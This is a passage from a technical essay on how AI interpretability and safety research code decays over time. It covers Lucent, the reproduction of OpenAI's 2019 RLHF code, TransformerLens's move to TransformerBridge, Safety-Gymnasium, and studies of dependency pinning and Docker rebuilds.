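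Others rewrote Lucid's methods for PyTorch. Lim Swee Kiat started one such version, Lucent, in May 2020, more than two years before Colab removed TensorFlow 1, so the removal did not prompt it. Many researchers preferred PyTorch and wanted the same tool there. A user of fast.ai, a library built on PyTorch, described a much smaller port in the forum post *Feature visualization in the style of Tensorflow Lucid*. It produced some interesting images with simple code, but included only one of Lucid's many techniques for improving them, a random shift of the image between steps. *Luna*, a separate package on GitHub for people who wanted to stay with TensorFlow, was built for version 2 because Lucid did not support it.

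Since PyTorch has no graph in which to look up layers by name, Lucent attaches hooks to the model's modules. Its interface is much like Lucid's. The introductory example loads a trained copy of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and visualizes "mixed4a:476", channel 476 of the layer mixed4a. This can reproduce an image from a Distill article only if the model has the same weights as the one used in the article. If someone retrained the network from a different random start, channel 476 would probably detect something else.

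Lucent can also visualize other PyTorch models, but it is incomplete. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Lucent*, its developers recreated some of Lucid's notebooks and described the library as "pre-alpha", a stage before the first test version. Tom Lieberum later developed it further and wrote documentation. In *Welcome to Lucent's documentation!*, he presents it as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes.

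Lucent then began to rot as well. The developer of one GitHub fork reported that Lucent no longer worked with Colab's standard libraries, apparently because of newer versions of PyTorch and the image-processing library Kornia. This developer thought the original was abandoned and hoped to make a simpler version for teaching students. Another fork changes how Lucent selects a GPU, the kind of private adaptation that Bhatia and colleagues often found in forks.

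The original Lucent repository received changes as late as March 21, 2025. SourcePulse's *lucent*, an automated listing, later showed its last commit as six months old, with no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. Owotogbe and colleagues would count a tool as inactive at about that point. Anyone using Lucent now will probably have to try older versions of PyTorch and Kornia first.

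### OpenAI's code from 2019

OpenAI's preference-learning code became outdated even faster. The company announced the work on September 19, 2019, eleven days before TensorFlow 2.0 came out. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 with an early form of RLHF. People chose the best of several texts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained GPT-2 to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

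In two stylistic tasks, the model had to continue a passage in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. The descriptive task needed only about 5,000 human judgments, while summarization took 60,000. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the human judges preferred summaries with sentences copied from the source text, so the model learned to copy.

Ecosyste.ms' *openai/lm-human-preferences* reproduces the repository's README, which describes the environment unusually precisely. OpenAI tested the code with Python 3.7.3, TensorFlow 1.13.1, CUDA 10.0 and cuDNN 7.6.2 (Nvidia's library of neural-network routines) on machines with eight V100 GPUs. It tested only the smallest GPT-2, although its announcement described results for a model with 774 million parameters. OpenAI also released the human judgments and trained models, so users could skip the first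 stages.

The README marks the project as "Archive", with no updates expected, although OpenAI had not made the repository read-only on GitHub as of April 2025. OpenAI did make one important repair, replacing the old addresses in the code when it moved its files from Google's cloud to Microsoft's. It also warned that the code might no longer work.

Interest in the code returned after ChatGPT made RLHF famous. In October 2023, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra published their reproduction with Hugging Face. They wanted a short, readable version of the method and a list of the details that make it work. They chose the 2019 code despite its age because OpenAI had evaluated it thoroughly, so they had something to compare their version with.

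### What the engineers needed from the original

They first needed the old program to run, because they wanted the new version to match its learning curves, which show how the reward changes during training. OpenAI's code processes a large batch of texts at once, divided among eight GPUs. It doesn't support gradient accumulation, which processes a batch in smaller pieces and updates the weights once at the end. Without it, both a single GPU and eight 16-gigabyte V100s ran out of memory. The newer A100s had enough memory but didn't work with TensorFlow 1. Only the eight 32-gigabyte V100s worked, and renting them cost $31.21 an hour.

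In *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, shuyuthriving asked for the missing book passages and Reddit posts and was told they were no longer available. For the stylistic tasks, the engineers used a public collection of books instead. OpenAI's program selected passages that began after one period and ended at another, but the new collection was already split into sentences, so the engineers turned that step off.

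Losing the original data did less damage than it might have, because the engineers could still compare the old and new programs by running both on the substitute. If the curves matched, the new program did the same thing as the old one, even if neither reproduced the exact numbers in the 2019 paper.

They could not have worked from papers alone. OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization says the initial weights of the reward model's last layer are drawn from N(0, 1/(d+1)), where d is the width of the model. Hugging Face regards this as a typo for 1/√(d+1), which is what the code has. The discrepancy may only be a matter of notation, since some writers put the variance in second place and others the standard deviation. For the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, reading 1/(d+1) as the variance gives a standard deviation of 0.036, which matches the code, while reading it as the standard deviation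 gives 0.0013.

### Matching the old program step by step

Learning curves give little indication of where a mistake lies, because the model generates new text at every step and a small early difference affects all later training. Huang therefore recorded the texts, responses and rewards from a run of the old program, along with measurements from its first two epochs. Feeding the same texts and rewards into the new program removes the randomness of text generation, so any remaining difference must come from the calculations. Huang's *lm-human-preferences-debug*, posted under the username vwxyzjn, also contains two files of saved weights and gradients, each about 2 gigabytes. One has "sgd" in its name, which usually stands for stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer than Adam. Huang may have used it to check the gradients separately from the optimizer.

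The engineers first had to match the model's output for a fixed text. OpenAI's code fills short texts with a padding token and skips these positions when it numbers the words. Hugging Face's Transformers library gave the same result only when the engineers put the padding on the left and supplied the position numbers themselves. The two programs' scores for possible next words then agreed to within about 0.0001. During text generation, however, Transformers adjusts the numbering on its own, and supplying the numbers as well ruined the output.

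The old code also generates responses of a fixed length, even if the model produces the token that marks the end of a text, where Transformers normally stops. Turning off this early stop in a separate settings object had no effect because the model's own settings overrode it, so the engineers had to change those instead.

TensorFlow and PyTorch also calculate variance differently, which affects OpenAI's code because it rescales rewards by their standard deviation. TensorFlow divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values n, while PyTorch divides it by n − 1 by default. For nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, the variance is 0.0667 in TensorFlow and 0.0750 in PyTorch, and the lowest reward after rescaling is 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch. The difference shrinks quickly with more values, and at 10,000 the variances differ by only 0.01 percent. Changing one setting was enough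 to correct it.

### Two versions of Adam

The optimizer caused the more serious difference described earlier: with the same value of the small constant ε, PyTorch's Adam allows larger changes early in training than TensorFlow's. The full formulas show why. PyTorch updates a weight θ at step t as follows:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, and m and v are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient. The averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam corrects them: m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly the averages change.

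TensorFlow uses a different order of calculation:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − αₜ · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε), with αₜ = α · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

Both formulas come from the paper by Kingma and Ba that introduced the method, *Adam* (2014). They offered the second as a more efficient way to do the calculation, and wrote its constant as ε̂ to distinguish it from ε. To compare the two, multiply the top and bottom of PyTorch's fraction by √(1 − β₂ᵗ):

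θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − αₜ · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε · √(1 − β₂ᵗ))

This formula matches TensorFlow's except for the last term. The two are equal if ε̂ = ε · √(1 − β₂ᵗ), but both libraries call the constant `eps` and accept one fixed value for it, so copying the setting from an old script to a new one produces a different optimizer.

The difference mainly affects weights with tiny gradients, as the first step shows. If the gradient is g and the learning rate is α, PyTorch changes the weight by α · g/(|g| + ε). TensorFlow changes it by α · g/(|g| + ε/√(1 − β₂)), and with the usual β₂ of 0.999, the last term is about 32 times ε. Hugging Face's own comparison uses an ε of 0.00001. With that value and a gradient of 0.01, PyTorch moves the weight by 99.9 percent of the learning rate and TensorFlow by 97 percent. With a gradient of 0.00001, PyTorch moves it by 50 percent and TensorFlow by only 3 percent.

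The engineers used the recorded texts and rewards to measure the consequences. After two epochs, they compared each response token's probability with its probability before training. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), discourages large changes by clipping the ratio of the new probability to the old one when it differs from 1 by more than 0.2.

| | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
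|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio for any token | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Lowest ratio for any token | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |

With PyTorch's Adam, one token became 81 percent more likely, compared with 23 percent in the original. The custom optimizer came close to the original on every measure, which is good evidence that ε caused most of the gap.

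In one run of GPT-2 XL, the largest version, PyTorch's Adam pushed the model's distance from its starting point to 17.5. The target is 6, and the training procedure adjusts its penalty to keep the distance near that value. If the engineers had compared only the final rewards of the smallest GPT-2, they would probably have missed the problem, and anyone who later used the code on a larger model would have run into it.

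### What the reproduction achieved

On the two stylistic tasks, the new PyTorch program's learning curves were nearly identical to those of OpenAI's code. The engineers also wrote a version in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, according to the summary of Hugging Face's presentation at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

The engineers did not reproduce the 2019 summarization results. A training run took almost four days and used only about 30 percent of the GPUs' capacity, so each attempt cost nearly $3,000. The rewards went up, but the model did not learn to copy sentences as Ziegler and colleagues had reported. It seemed to have overfitted instead. The change of data could have contributed, but the engineers did not establish the cause.

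In March 2024, Huang returned to summarization with a larger group from Hugging Face and its partners. They reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work, which had used a later version of the code, by training newer models from the Pythia family, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, on H100 GPUs. They repeated the training with four random seeds and published the failed runs too. Larger models wrote better summaries, as OpenAI had found, and the two largest did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, which is less direct than having people compare them. The work also no longer tested whether a new program does exactly what an old one did, but it showed that the method works on models and hardware that didn't exist when OpenAI published it.

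### Why somebody revived these projects

RLHF had become the standard way to train chatbots, so a company with its own engineers and GPUs had good reason to spend months on four-year-old RLHF code. Individuals made their own versions of Lucid because they wanted to study image models, use the library they already knew, or teach a class. They had no comparable budget, and their versions are less complete and less thoroughly tested than the company's.

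Lucid's Apache license and the MIT license on OpenAI's code let anyone modify and republish them. Lucid was also easier to rebuild from its published description, because its basic method is one short formula and people can see whether the resulting image looks right. Training a language model involves dozens of details that affect the result without leaving a visible trace, so the engineers needed a working copy of the original code. OpenAI's list of exact versions helped them get one.

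These cases are weak evidence of how often abandoned safety research is revived, because projects that nobody wanted to revive leave no such record. They suggest that it is better to port code while the original still runs. Hugging Face could rent V100s in 2023, but the next group to port the 2019 code may not be able to run the original. That group can still check its first training steps against the values Huang saved.

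## What does it take to keep an interpretability library current?

Lucid and OpenAI's 2019 code did not change while the software they depended on did. TransformerLens, a Python library for studying the internals of language models, has received updates since 2022, but some of them broke experiments that other people had built on it.

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He explains in its README that he found plenty of open-source software for running and training models but very little for looking inside them. He took much of the interface from Garcon, Anthropic's tool.

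TransformerLens lets a user record or replace any intermediate activation while a model runs. In its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a few lines of code switch off one attention head in GPT-2's first layer, which raises the model's prediction error on a sample text from 3.999 to 4.117.

The notebook also demonstrates activation patching, a way to find where a model holds the information it needs. GPT-2 reads that John and Mary went to the store and that "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and has to predict the next word. Its score for "John" is 4.28 higher than its score for "Mary". When John gives the milk instead, the difference is −2.74. The user then runs the second sentence again, but copies in the activation from the first sentence at one layer and one word, and measures how much of the difference d comes back:

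recovery = (d + 2.74) / (4.28 + 2.74)

A recovery near 1 means the copied activation carried the relevant information. Repeating the measurement for every layer and word shows that the information stays at the giver's name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the end of the sentence.

### One transformer for every model

Before version 3 of TransformerLens, users loaded models through a class called HookedTransformer, which copies a model's weights from Hugging Face into a single transformer implementation. The same part therefore has the same name in GPT-2 and Llama, and users could often run an analysis written for GPT-2 on another model by changing only the model's name.

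Whenever a lab released a new architecture, somebody had to reimplement it in TransformerLens and check that the outputs matched Hugging Face's. According to the library's release notes, version 2.9.0 brought several models closer to the originals and fixed strange outputs from the Bloom family. People who had studied those models with an earlier version may have been working with versions that differed slightly from the originals.

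The developers also made breaking changes to the library's interface after renaming it from EasyTransformer. Arthur Conmy and Alex Variengien of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used an early version to work out how GPT-2 solves the John and Mary task. Their code now needs either the old library or some rewriting to run.

Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, became primary maintainer in April 2024 and found more such breaks while updating the demos. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, he warned that a project written for version 1.0 could not reliably move to 1.17, mostly because developers had renamed things. He adopted semantic versioning, in which developers raise the first version number whenever they remove something that users' code may rely on. Code written for 2.0 was supposed to keep working throughout version 2.

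### Wrapping the original model

Jonah Larson took over from Meyer in February 2026 and announced a different design on April 17 in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). The new class, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's own implementation and attaches hooks to it. For each architecture, an adapter file records where Hugging Face put the embedding, attention modules and other standard parts. Contributors now mostly have to describe a model's layout instead of reproducing its calculations.

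TransformerLens supported about two dozen model families at version 2.0 and 48 architectures at the launch of 3.0. By September 2026, its *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* gave the total as more than 15,000 models in over 140 families. Not all of them have passed a test. For some families, the developers checked the adapter on a tiny model with random weights and listed the full-size models as unverified.

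Wrapping saves work on new models, but it ties the library more closely to Hugging Face's internals. According to TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, the project's instructions for AI coding agents, every minor release of the Transformers library can break an adapter, and these releases have become much more frequent since version 5. TransformerLens requires Transformers 5.4 or later and sets no upper limit, so a fresh installation can include a release that nobody has tried with the adapters.

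HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but the developers have deprecated it, and TransformerLens' *Contributing* announces its removal in the next major version. Until then they are maintaining two systems with largely the same features, and changes made to only one have been a steady source of bugs. They have also switched off HookedTransformer's end-to-end acceptance tests because tests were interfering with each other. Anyone who stays on HookedTransformer to keep old results stable is relying on the less tested of the two systems.

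### Folding layer normalization

The two systems also give different numbers for the same model because HookedTransformer, by default, rewrites the model's weights as it loads them, while TransformerBridge leaves them unchanged. The rewriting makes the model easier to analyze without changing its predictions.

The most important rewrite concerns layer normalization. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Before a layer of GPT-2 reads the vector x, the model normalizes it:

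x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of the entries of x and σ is their standard deviation. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out.) The model then multiplies each entry of x̂ by a learned number from the vector w and adds another from the vector b. The layer multiplies the result by its weight matrix W and adds its own bias c:

y = (x̂ ⊙ w + b)W + c

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, which has the same effect as multiplying by a matrix with w on its diagonal. *Further comments*, part of the library's documentation, uses this to rearrange the formula:

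y = x̂(diag(w)W) + (bW + c)

When HookedTransformer loads a model, it calculates W′ = diag(w)W and c′ = bW + c once, after which it no longer needs w and b. This is called folding. The division by σ can't be folded in because σ depends on the input.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, (5, 1), and the next step calculates the score of one word. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so x̂ is (1, −1). Let w be (3, 0.5), b be (1, 2), W be a column with the entries 2 and 4, and c be 1. Without folding, the normalization step outputs (4, 1.5), and the score is 4 · 2 + 1.5 · 4 + 1 = 15. With folding, the step outputs (1, −1), W′ has the entries 6 and 2, and c′ is 11. The score is 6 − 2 + 11, which is again 15.

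The two versions give the same final score, but a researcher who records the output of the normalization step gets (4, 1.5) from one and (1, −1) from the other.

Using the wrong version of the weights can reverse a conclusion. In direct logit attribution, a researcher multiplies one component's contribution by the model's last weight matrix to see which words it favors. In this example, if a component contributes (1, −1) to the normalized stream, it raises the word's score by 6 − 2 = 4, as calculated with the folded weights. The raw weights give 2 − 4 = −2, so the component would appear to suppress the word.

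HookedTransformer's other default changes also preserve the model's predictions:

| Change | Why predictions stay the same | What differs inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Centering the weights that write to the residual stream | The next normalization subtracts the average anyway | Values and length of the residual stream |
| Centering the weights that produce word scores | Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged | Individual scores, but not the differences between them |
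| Folding value biases | Attention weights add up to 1, so the bias always contributes the same amount | Value vectors and the attention layer's bias |

In the example, centering turns the stream from (5, 1) into (2, −2), which reduces its length from 5.1 to 2.8. A paper that reports how the stream grows from layer to layer could therefore show different curves for the same model. Neuron inputs, queries, keys and attention weights don't change, apart from rounding, so old results about them should still hold after the switch.

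Folding can also reveal a bias that is easy to miss in the raw model. GPT-2 has no separate bias on its word scores, but folding turns the learned b in its last normalization into one. This bias favors common words over rare ones. It adds 2.90 to the score for "John" and 1.60 to the score for "Mary", which by itself makes "John" 3.7 times as likely as "Mary". That gap is almost a third of the 4.28 that GPT-2 showed in the patching experiment, so a researcher who attributes the whole 4.28 to attention heads would overestimate their effect.

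The algebra behind the weight changes is exact, but computers introduce rounding errors. These errors matter in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks. A tiny error can change which subnetworks the model selects, making the outputs differ by much more than the original error. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* advises users of these models to skip the weight changes or calculate at higher precision.

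### What compatibility mode restores

Users of TransformerBridge can reproduce HookedTransformer's numbers by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading a model. This applies the folding and centering that HookedTransformer applied by default and that most research code written for it assumes. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends this mode for direct logit attribution and for measuring the residual stream, but advises against it for comparing a model's scores with Hugging Face's.

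In TransformerLens' migration guide, a short notebook needs a new import, a new loading command and an extra call that processes the weights. Someone who makes only the first two changes gets a program that runs without an error but uses raw weights.

Compatibility mode also restores the old hook names, such as `hook_resid_pre` for what is now `hook_in`. The migration guide says the old names work as soon as the model loads, but the page on compatibility mode says they work only after the call that enables it. A user can check by confirming that every hook records something. Some old names refer to a different place in the calculation in OLMo 2, which normalizes at a different point, and others have no equivalent in DeepSeek's compressed attention.

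Compatibility mode has also failed on some newer models. In mid-2026, the developers found and fixed a crash on the GLM family and a bug on StarCoder2 that shifted log-probabilities by 0.03 without an error, which changes a probability by about 3 percent. Their automated checks had missed both bugs because the developers ran the checks without HookedTransformer as a reference, which skipped the only tests that used compatibility mode. On VaultGemma, the scores moved by 9.6, more than twice the John and Mary difference, even with every weight change disabled, and the developers excluded that test for the model.

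The same round of work uncovered a more general bug. TransformerBridge's wrappers had stayed in training mode, so attention could apply dropout, which randomly zeroes values, even when a researcher was running the model without training it. Two runs on the same text could then give different results.

The developers tell a bug from rounding by repeating the comparison in float64, a format with about twice as many digits as float32. Rounding differences shrink by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while a difference caused by a bug stays about the same size.

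### Old experiments or new models

A researcher with a HookedTransformer notebook from 2023 could freeze the library at the version the notebook used. That gives the best chance of reproducing the old numbers, including any that came from bugs the developers have since fixed. But the frozen library will never support later models, and version 2 covered only about 200. Moving to TransformerBridge makes thousands more available, but an apparent difference between two models may then come from loading them in different ways.

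Some old code will stop working altogether when HookedTransformer disappears. The discussion under *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* includes a snippet that loads a version of GPT-2 without layer normalization through HookedTransformer, turns off folding, and directly changes a constant in each of the library's normalization modules. The model's weights will outlast that code, but someone will have to work out what the snippet did and write an equivalent for the new class.

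Version 3 is the best release for doing this because it contains both systems. A researcher can load GPT-2 through each in the same environment, run the same text, and compare the activations an experiment uses. If they match in compatibility mode, the researcher can move to a newer model with some confidence. After the old system is removed, the comparison will require two environments. Larson hopes to complete the transition within about a year of the April release, though he has not made the removal date official. The release that removes the old system may also remove the old hook names.

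### What maintenance costs

This upkeep costs little for the number of people it benefits. On Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly, Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of his work on TransformerBridge and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have paid him to manage the library through the rest of 2025. Nanda funded two months, and Meyer later reported that he had enough funding for full-time development until the end of that year.

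At $5,000 a month, Meyer's time would cost $60,000 a year, which is low for an engineer with almost 15 years of experience. One supporter counted more than 500 public repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta and from the AI safety organizations METR and Apollo Research. Divided among those repositories, the cost would be about $120 each per year, not counting volunteers' time.

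When Meyer asked for funding, he had a proof of concept and expected a beta version within two months. The finished release took more than a year of work and came almost two years after version 2.0. Meyer had stepped back by then, and Larson, whom he had introduced to the project, finished it. The README names both as maintainers, but the library has mostly had one person in charge at a time. Meyer and Larson, its two most recent lead maintainers, are professional software engineers rather than researchers.

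Much of a maintainer's work is reviewing other people's code. In Meyer's first month, the project merged about 30 contributions from around 20 people, many of which had waited a long time. AI has made writing code easier. Larson planned a tool to have Claude draft adapters, and the project's change history now lists Claude as co-author of dozens of adapters. Review remains a bottleneck, at least for larger projects. Hugging Face reports in *Contribute to Transformers* that agent-written contributions have overwhelmed its reviewers, and it asks first-time contributors not to use coding agents.

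Upkeep may also be a poor fit for grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has supported much independent AI safety work, is closing. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, its replacement will fund early-stage projects quickly and accept that some will fail. A four-year-old library that mainly needs maintenance is a different kind of project.

### PySvelte, Gym and Safety Gym

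An abandoned tool is easier to replace when it does one small job. PySvelte, Anthropic's library for interactive pictures of attention, is no longer maintained, and Alan Cooney built CircuitsVis on the same idea. The TransformerLens demo uses CircuitsVis and keeps PySvelte only as a backup. Both libraries draw attention weights already calculated by another program, so switching affects the pictures but not the measurements.

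CircuitsVis can still rot. In the demo, each visualization loads its drawing code from unpkg, a public host for JavaScript, through a URL with no version number. A notebook saved years ago therefore depends on unpkg and loads whatever version it now serves.

The move from Gym to Gymnasium affected many more people. OpenAI released Gym in 2016 as a common interface between reinforcement-learning programs and the simulated environments they train in. Volunteers took over its maintenance in 2021. In October 2022 they moved development to a fork called Gymnasium, under a new nonprofit, the Farama Foundation, and stopped updating Gym.

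Shortly before the move, the volunteers had changed what a program gets back after each action. Older versions returned four values, including `done`, which showed that an episode had ended. The new interface returns five because it distinguishes an episode that really ended from one that hit a time limit. Scripts that expect four values stop with an error.

The new distinction corrects a common mistake in training. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as

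r + γV(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the expected future reward from the next state, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If a robot falls off a cliff, there is no future reward, and the value is just r. If the clock runs out while the robot is doing well, the future reward should still count. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 50, the correct value at the time limit is 50.5, but a program that treats every ending alike uses 1. Someone who ports an old experiment has to keep that mistake to reproduce the published result, and remove it to get a better algorithm.

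OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 but did not keep it up to date. Its simulated robots have to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and it records a cost whenever they fail to avoid one. It relied on mujoco-py, an interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator that OpenAI also stopped maintaining. In 2023, Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University released Safety-Gymnasium, which recreates the idea using Gymnasium and MuJoCo's newer official interface. It returns the cost as a separate sixth value, whereas Safety Gym included it in the extra information.

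The successor, Safety-Gymnasium, lets researchers continue this work on current software and has more robots and tasks than the original. But the physics interface and the task code both changed, so a difference between a 2019 score and a new one may come from the environment. To compare an old safety algorithm with a current one, a researcher should train both in Safety-Gymnasium instead of copying the old score from the paper.

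## Do pinned versions and containers keep code runnable?

TransformerLens stays current because someone maintains it. A team that can't pay for maintenance can instead freeze the environment, so that the old code keeps using the same library versions even after developers release new ones. Methods range from a list of package names to a complete copy of the installed software.

### Six ways to freeze the 2021 repository

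The student's dependency file names PyTorch and NumPy without versions. She could have pinned exact versions of PyTorch, NumPy and Transformers, writing "torch==1.8.1" for PyTorch. With a suitable version of Python, pip would then install the same versions of all three in 2026. But pip would still choose the versions of everything those libraries need. Transformers 4.5, for example, needs a download library called requests and accepts any version of it.

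The command `pip freeze` closes this gap by listing every installed package with its exact version, including those the student never chose. It doesn't record the Python version, and pip can't install Python. Conda, another installer, can do both.

A lock file also records a hash of each package file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one byte does. pip can reject any file with the wrong hash, which catches replaced files. A hash also distinguishes PyTorch builds for different CUDA versions, which "torch==2.0.1" does not. But the lock file doesn't contain the packages. If the package index stops offering one, users have to find a copy elsewhere, and the hash can only confirm that it's the right one.

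A Dockerfile also covers software outside Python. It is a short list of instructions that names a base image to start from, installs system packages, copies the project's files and runs commands such as pip. Docker, the most widely used container software, follows the instructions and saves the result as a container image. The student might have started from `nvidia/cuda:10.2-base-ubuntu18.04`, an image with CUDA 10.2 on the Ubuntu 18.04 operating system. But every build downloads the software again, so any instruction that doesn't specify a version may install something newer than the student had.

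The finished image contains the installed files, so the group could start the program without downloading any packages. The student could also have put her trained weights in the image, so the group would not need access to her personal drive.

The functional package managers Nix and Guix instead build software from recipes that specify every input exactly, down to the compiler.

| What the student leaves behind | What it fixes | What can still go wrong in 2026 |
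|---|---|---|
| Package names | Which libraries the code needs | pip picks recent versions |
| Exact versions of the main libraries | Those libraries | Newer indirect dependencies, wrong Python |
| Lock file with hashes | Every Python package | Missing files, different system software |
| Dockerfile | The steps for building the environment | Missing base image or packages, newer versions |
| Stored container image | All installed files | Nobody kept the image |
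| Nix or Guix recipe | Sources and build steps of every package | Missing sources, proprietary GPU software |

None of these methods preserves the GPU driver or adds machine code for cards that appeared later.

### How many projects record their versions?

Most research repositories don't list the packages their code needs. Blum and Schenkel, in *Computational Reproducibility*, followed links from about 200,000 computer science publications to 151,759 repositories that were still accessible in December 2024. Only 46.6 percent contained any file that might help a reader rebuild the software environment, and 7.1 percent had files for Docker.

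Many existing dependency files are incomplete. Of 82,225 files for pip, 42.9 percent gave a version for every package, 31.8 percent for some and 18.4 percent for none. The 42.9 percent figure probably overstates how many files pin every package, because ranges such as "torch>=1.8" seem to count as versions. Another problem is that 7.4 percent of the files install something from a GitHub repository or a web address, and 2 percent from a folder on the author's computer. Conda files were more complete. About 60 percent gave a version for every package, and those that listed Python nearly always gave its version too.

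Thirty percent of the entries for NumPy, SciPy and pandas had no version, although Blum and Schenkel had expected researchers to be especially careful with them, since small updates to numerical libraries can change results. By contrast, 98.5 percent of the entries for certifi, a list of trusted website certificates, had a version. Hardly anyone would pin certifi on purpose, because old certificates expire. The most likely explanation is that many of the complete lists come from `pip freeze`, while authors who write their lists by hand tend to leave versions out.

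Recent conference papers do no better. In *Position*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) searched 1,008 repositories from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, for the two usual file names, one for pip and one for conda. The combined share was 39.2 percent, though the true share may be somewhat higher because they searched only the top folder of each repository. NeurIPS, another large conference, asks authors to provide these files, but its share was no higher than ICML's. One command creates either file, so effort can't be the main obstacle.

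The Kaggle experiment tested guessed versions, which worked worse than current ones, so it doesn't measure how much recorded versions help years later. There is better evidence for Dockerfiles, because some build services keep logs of exactly what once worked.

### Rebuilding 5,298 images

Many scientists expect Docker to solve the problem entirely. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, reviewed 60 articles, theses and guides that discuss Docker. One article stated that Docker "guarantees full computational reproducibility", and some texts treated sharing a Dockerfile as equivalent to sharing the image. Few offered evidence.

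The team then tested Dockerfiles that were known to have worked before. It used logs from GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build commands automatically. The logs included the Dockerfile, code revision and settings used to build each image. The team excluded builds that needed passwords, a different type of processor or preparation outside Docker, which left 5,298 builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023.

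Less than two years later, the team repeated each build in a fresh virtual machine, retrying any that failed for a temporary reason such as a full disk. This time 3,836 builds (72 percent) succeeded. A missing base image explained only 43 of the 1,462 failures.

An image can rebuild successfully and still contain different software from the original. Malka and colleagues still had the originals of 1,116 rebuilt images and could list the packages in both versions for 1,096 of them.

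| What matched for every package | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | 70 | 6% |
| First two parts of the version number | 271 | 25% |
| First part of the version number | 406 | 37% |
| Name only | 573 | 52% |

In the remaining 48 percent, the rebuilt image had gained or lost at least one package.

These criteria are strict, since an image fails if even one of its hundreds of packages differs. In a typical image, about 23 percent of the packages had a different version, but only about 3 percent differed in the first two parts of the version number and 1 percent in the first part. Most changes were therefore small updates. One large update can still break a program, as the move from NumPy 1 to NumPy 2 did. The team didn't run the programs in the rebuilt images, so it's unknown how many still worked.

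The usual advice on writing Dockerfiles made little difference. Malka and colleagues checked each file against 22 recommendations, such as pinning packages, deleting temporary files and starting from an official base image. In a regression analysis, the recommendations together explained about 5 percent of the variation in whether an image could still build and 12 percent of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version.

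Some forms of pinning slightly worsened results on some measures. One possible reason is that Linux distributions often remove the old version of a package from their servers when they publish an update. A Dockerfile that pins the old version then fails to build, while one that accepts any version still builds. Python's package index normally keeps old releases, so this is less of a problem for Python libraries.

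Docker's official images, a curated set that many other images start from, were more likely to rebuild. The team could rebuild 106 of the 121 official Dockerfiles it took from October 2023, or 88 percent. These files may last longer because experts write them, but they may also install less software than a typical project does, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Research code may do better or worse than 72 percent. The sample came from projects that were building images automatically in 2023, so most probably had active developers. Their Dockerfiles had also worked on GitHub's machines, whereas a researcher's may have worked only in the lab.

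### What half-life would 72 percent imply?

If Dockerfiles stopped building at a constant rate, one could calculate their half-life h, the time after which half of them fail. If a share S still builds after t years, then

h = t · ln 2 / (−ln S)

With t = 2 and S = 0.724, the half-life is 2 × 0.693 / 0.323, or 4.3 years. If the builds were 21 months old on average, it is 3.8 years. With the longer half-life, about 45 percent of Dockerfiles from 2021 would still build in 2026. The same calculation gives a half-life of about ten and a half years for the official images.

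These numbers are only illustrations, because the failure rate, as with the Kaggle notebooks, is probably not constant. It may fall over time because the most fragile Dockerfiles fail first. It can also jump. When Debian, a Linux distribution, moves an old release to its archive server, every Dockerfile that installs packages from the old address fails at once.

According to Malka and colleagues, Shabani and colleagues rebuilt a large set of working Dockerfiles every week for nine months. Shabani's group was looking for temporary failures, but found that many of the files stopped building for good.

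### A stranger's chances with a Dockerfile

The chance of success is lower than 72 percent for a repository picked at random. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) started with 2,000 GitHub repositories that had at least five stars and a Dockerfile changed in 2024. Only 1,123 (56 percent) had a Dockerfile that built.

This figure doesn't measure decay, because nobody had recorded whether the other Dockerfiles ever worked. The failures also include timeouts and repositories that were no longer accessible, and the test ran automatically, without the settings a project's own developers might have used. The group reviving the 2021 repository would be in much the same position unless the student had written down her build command.

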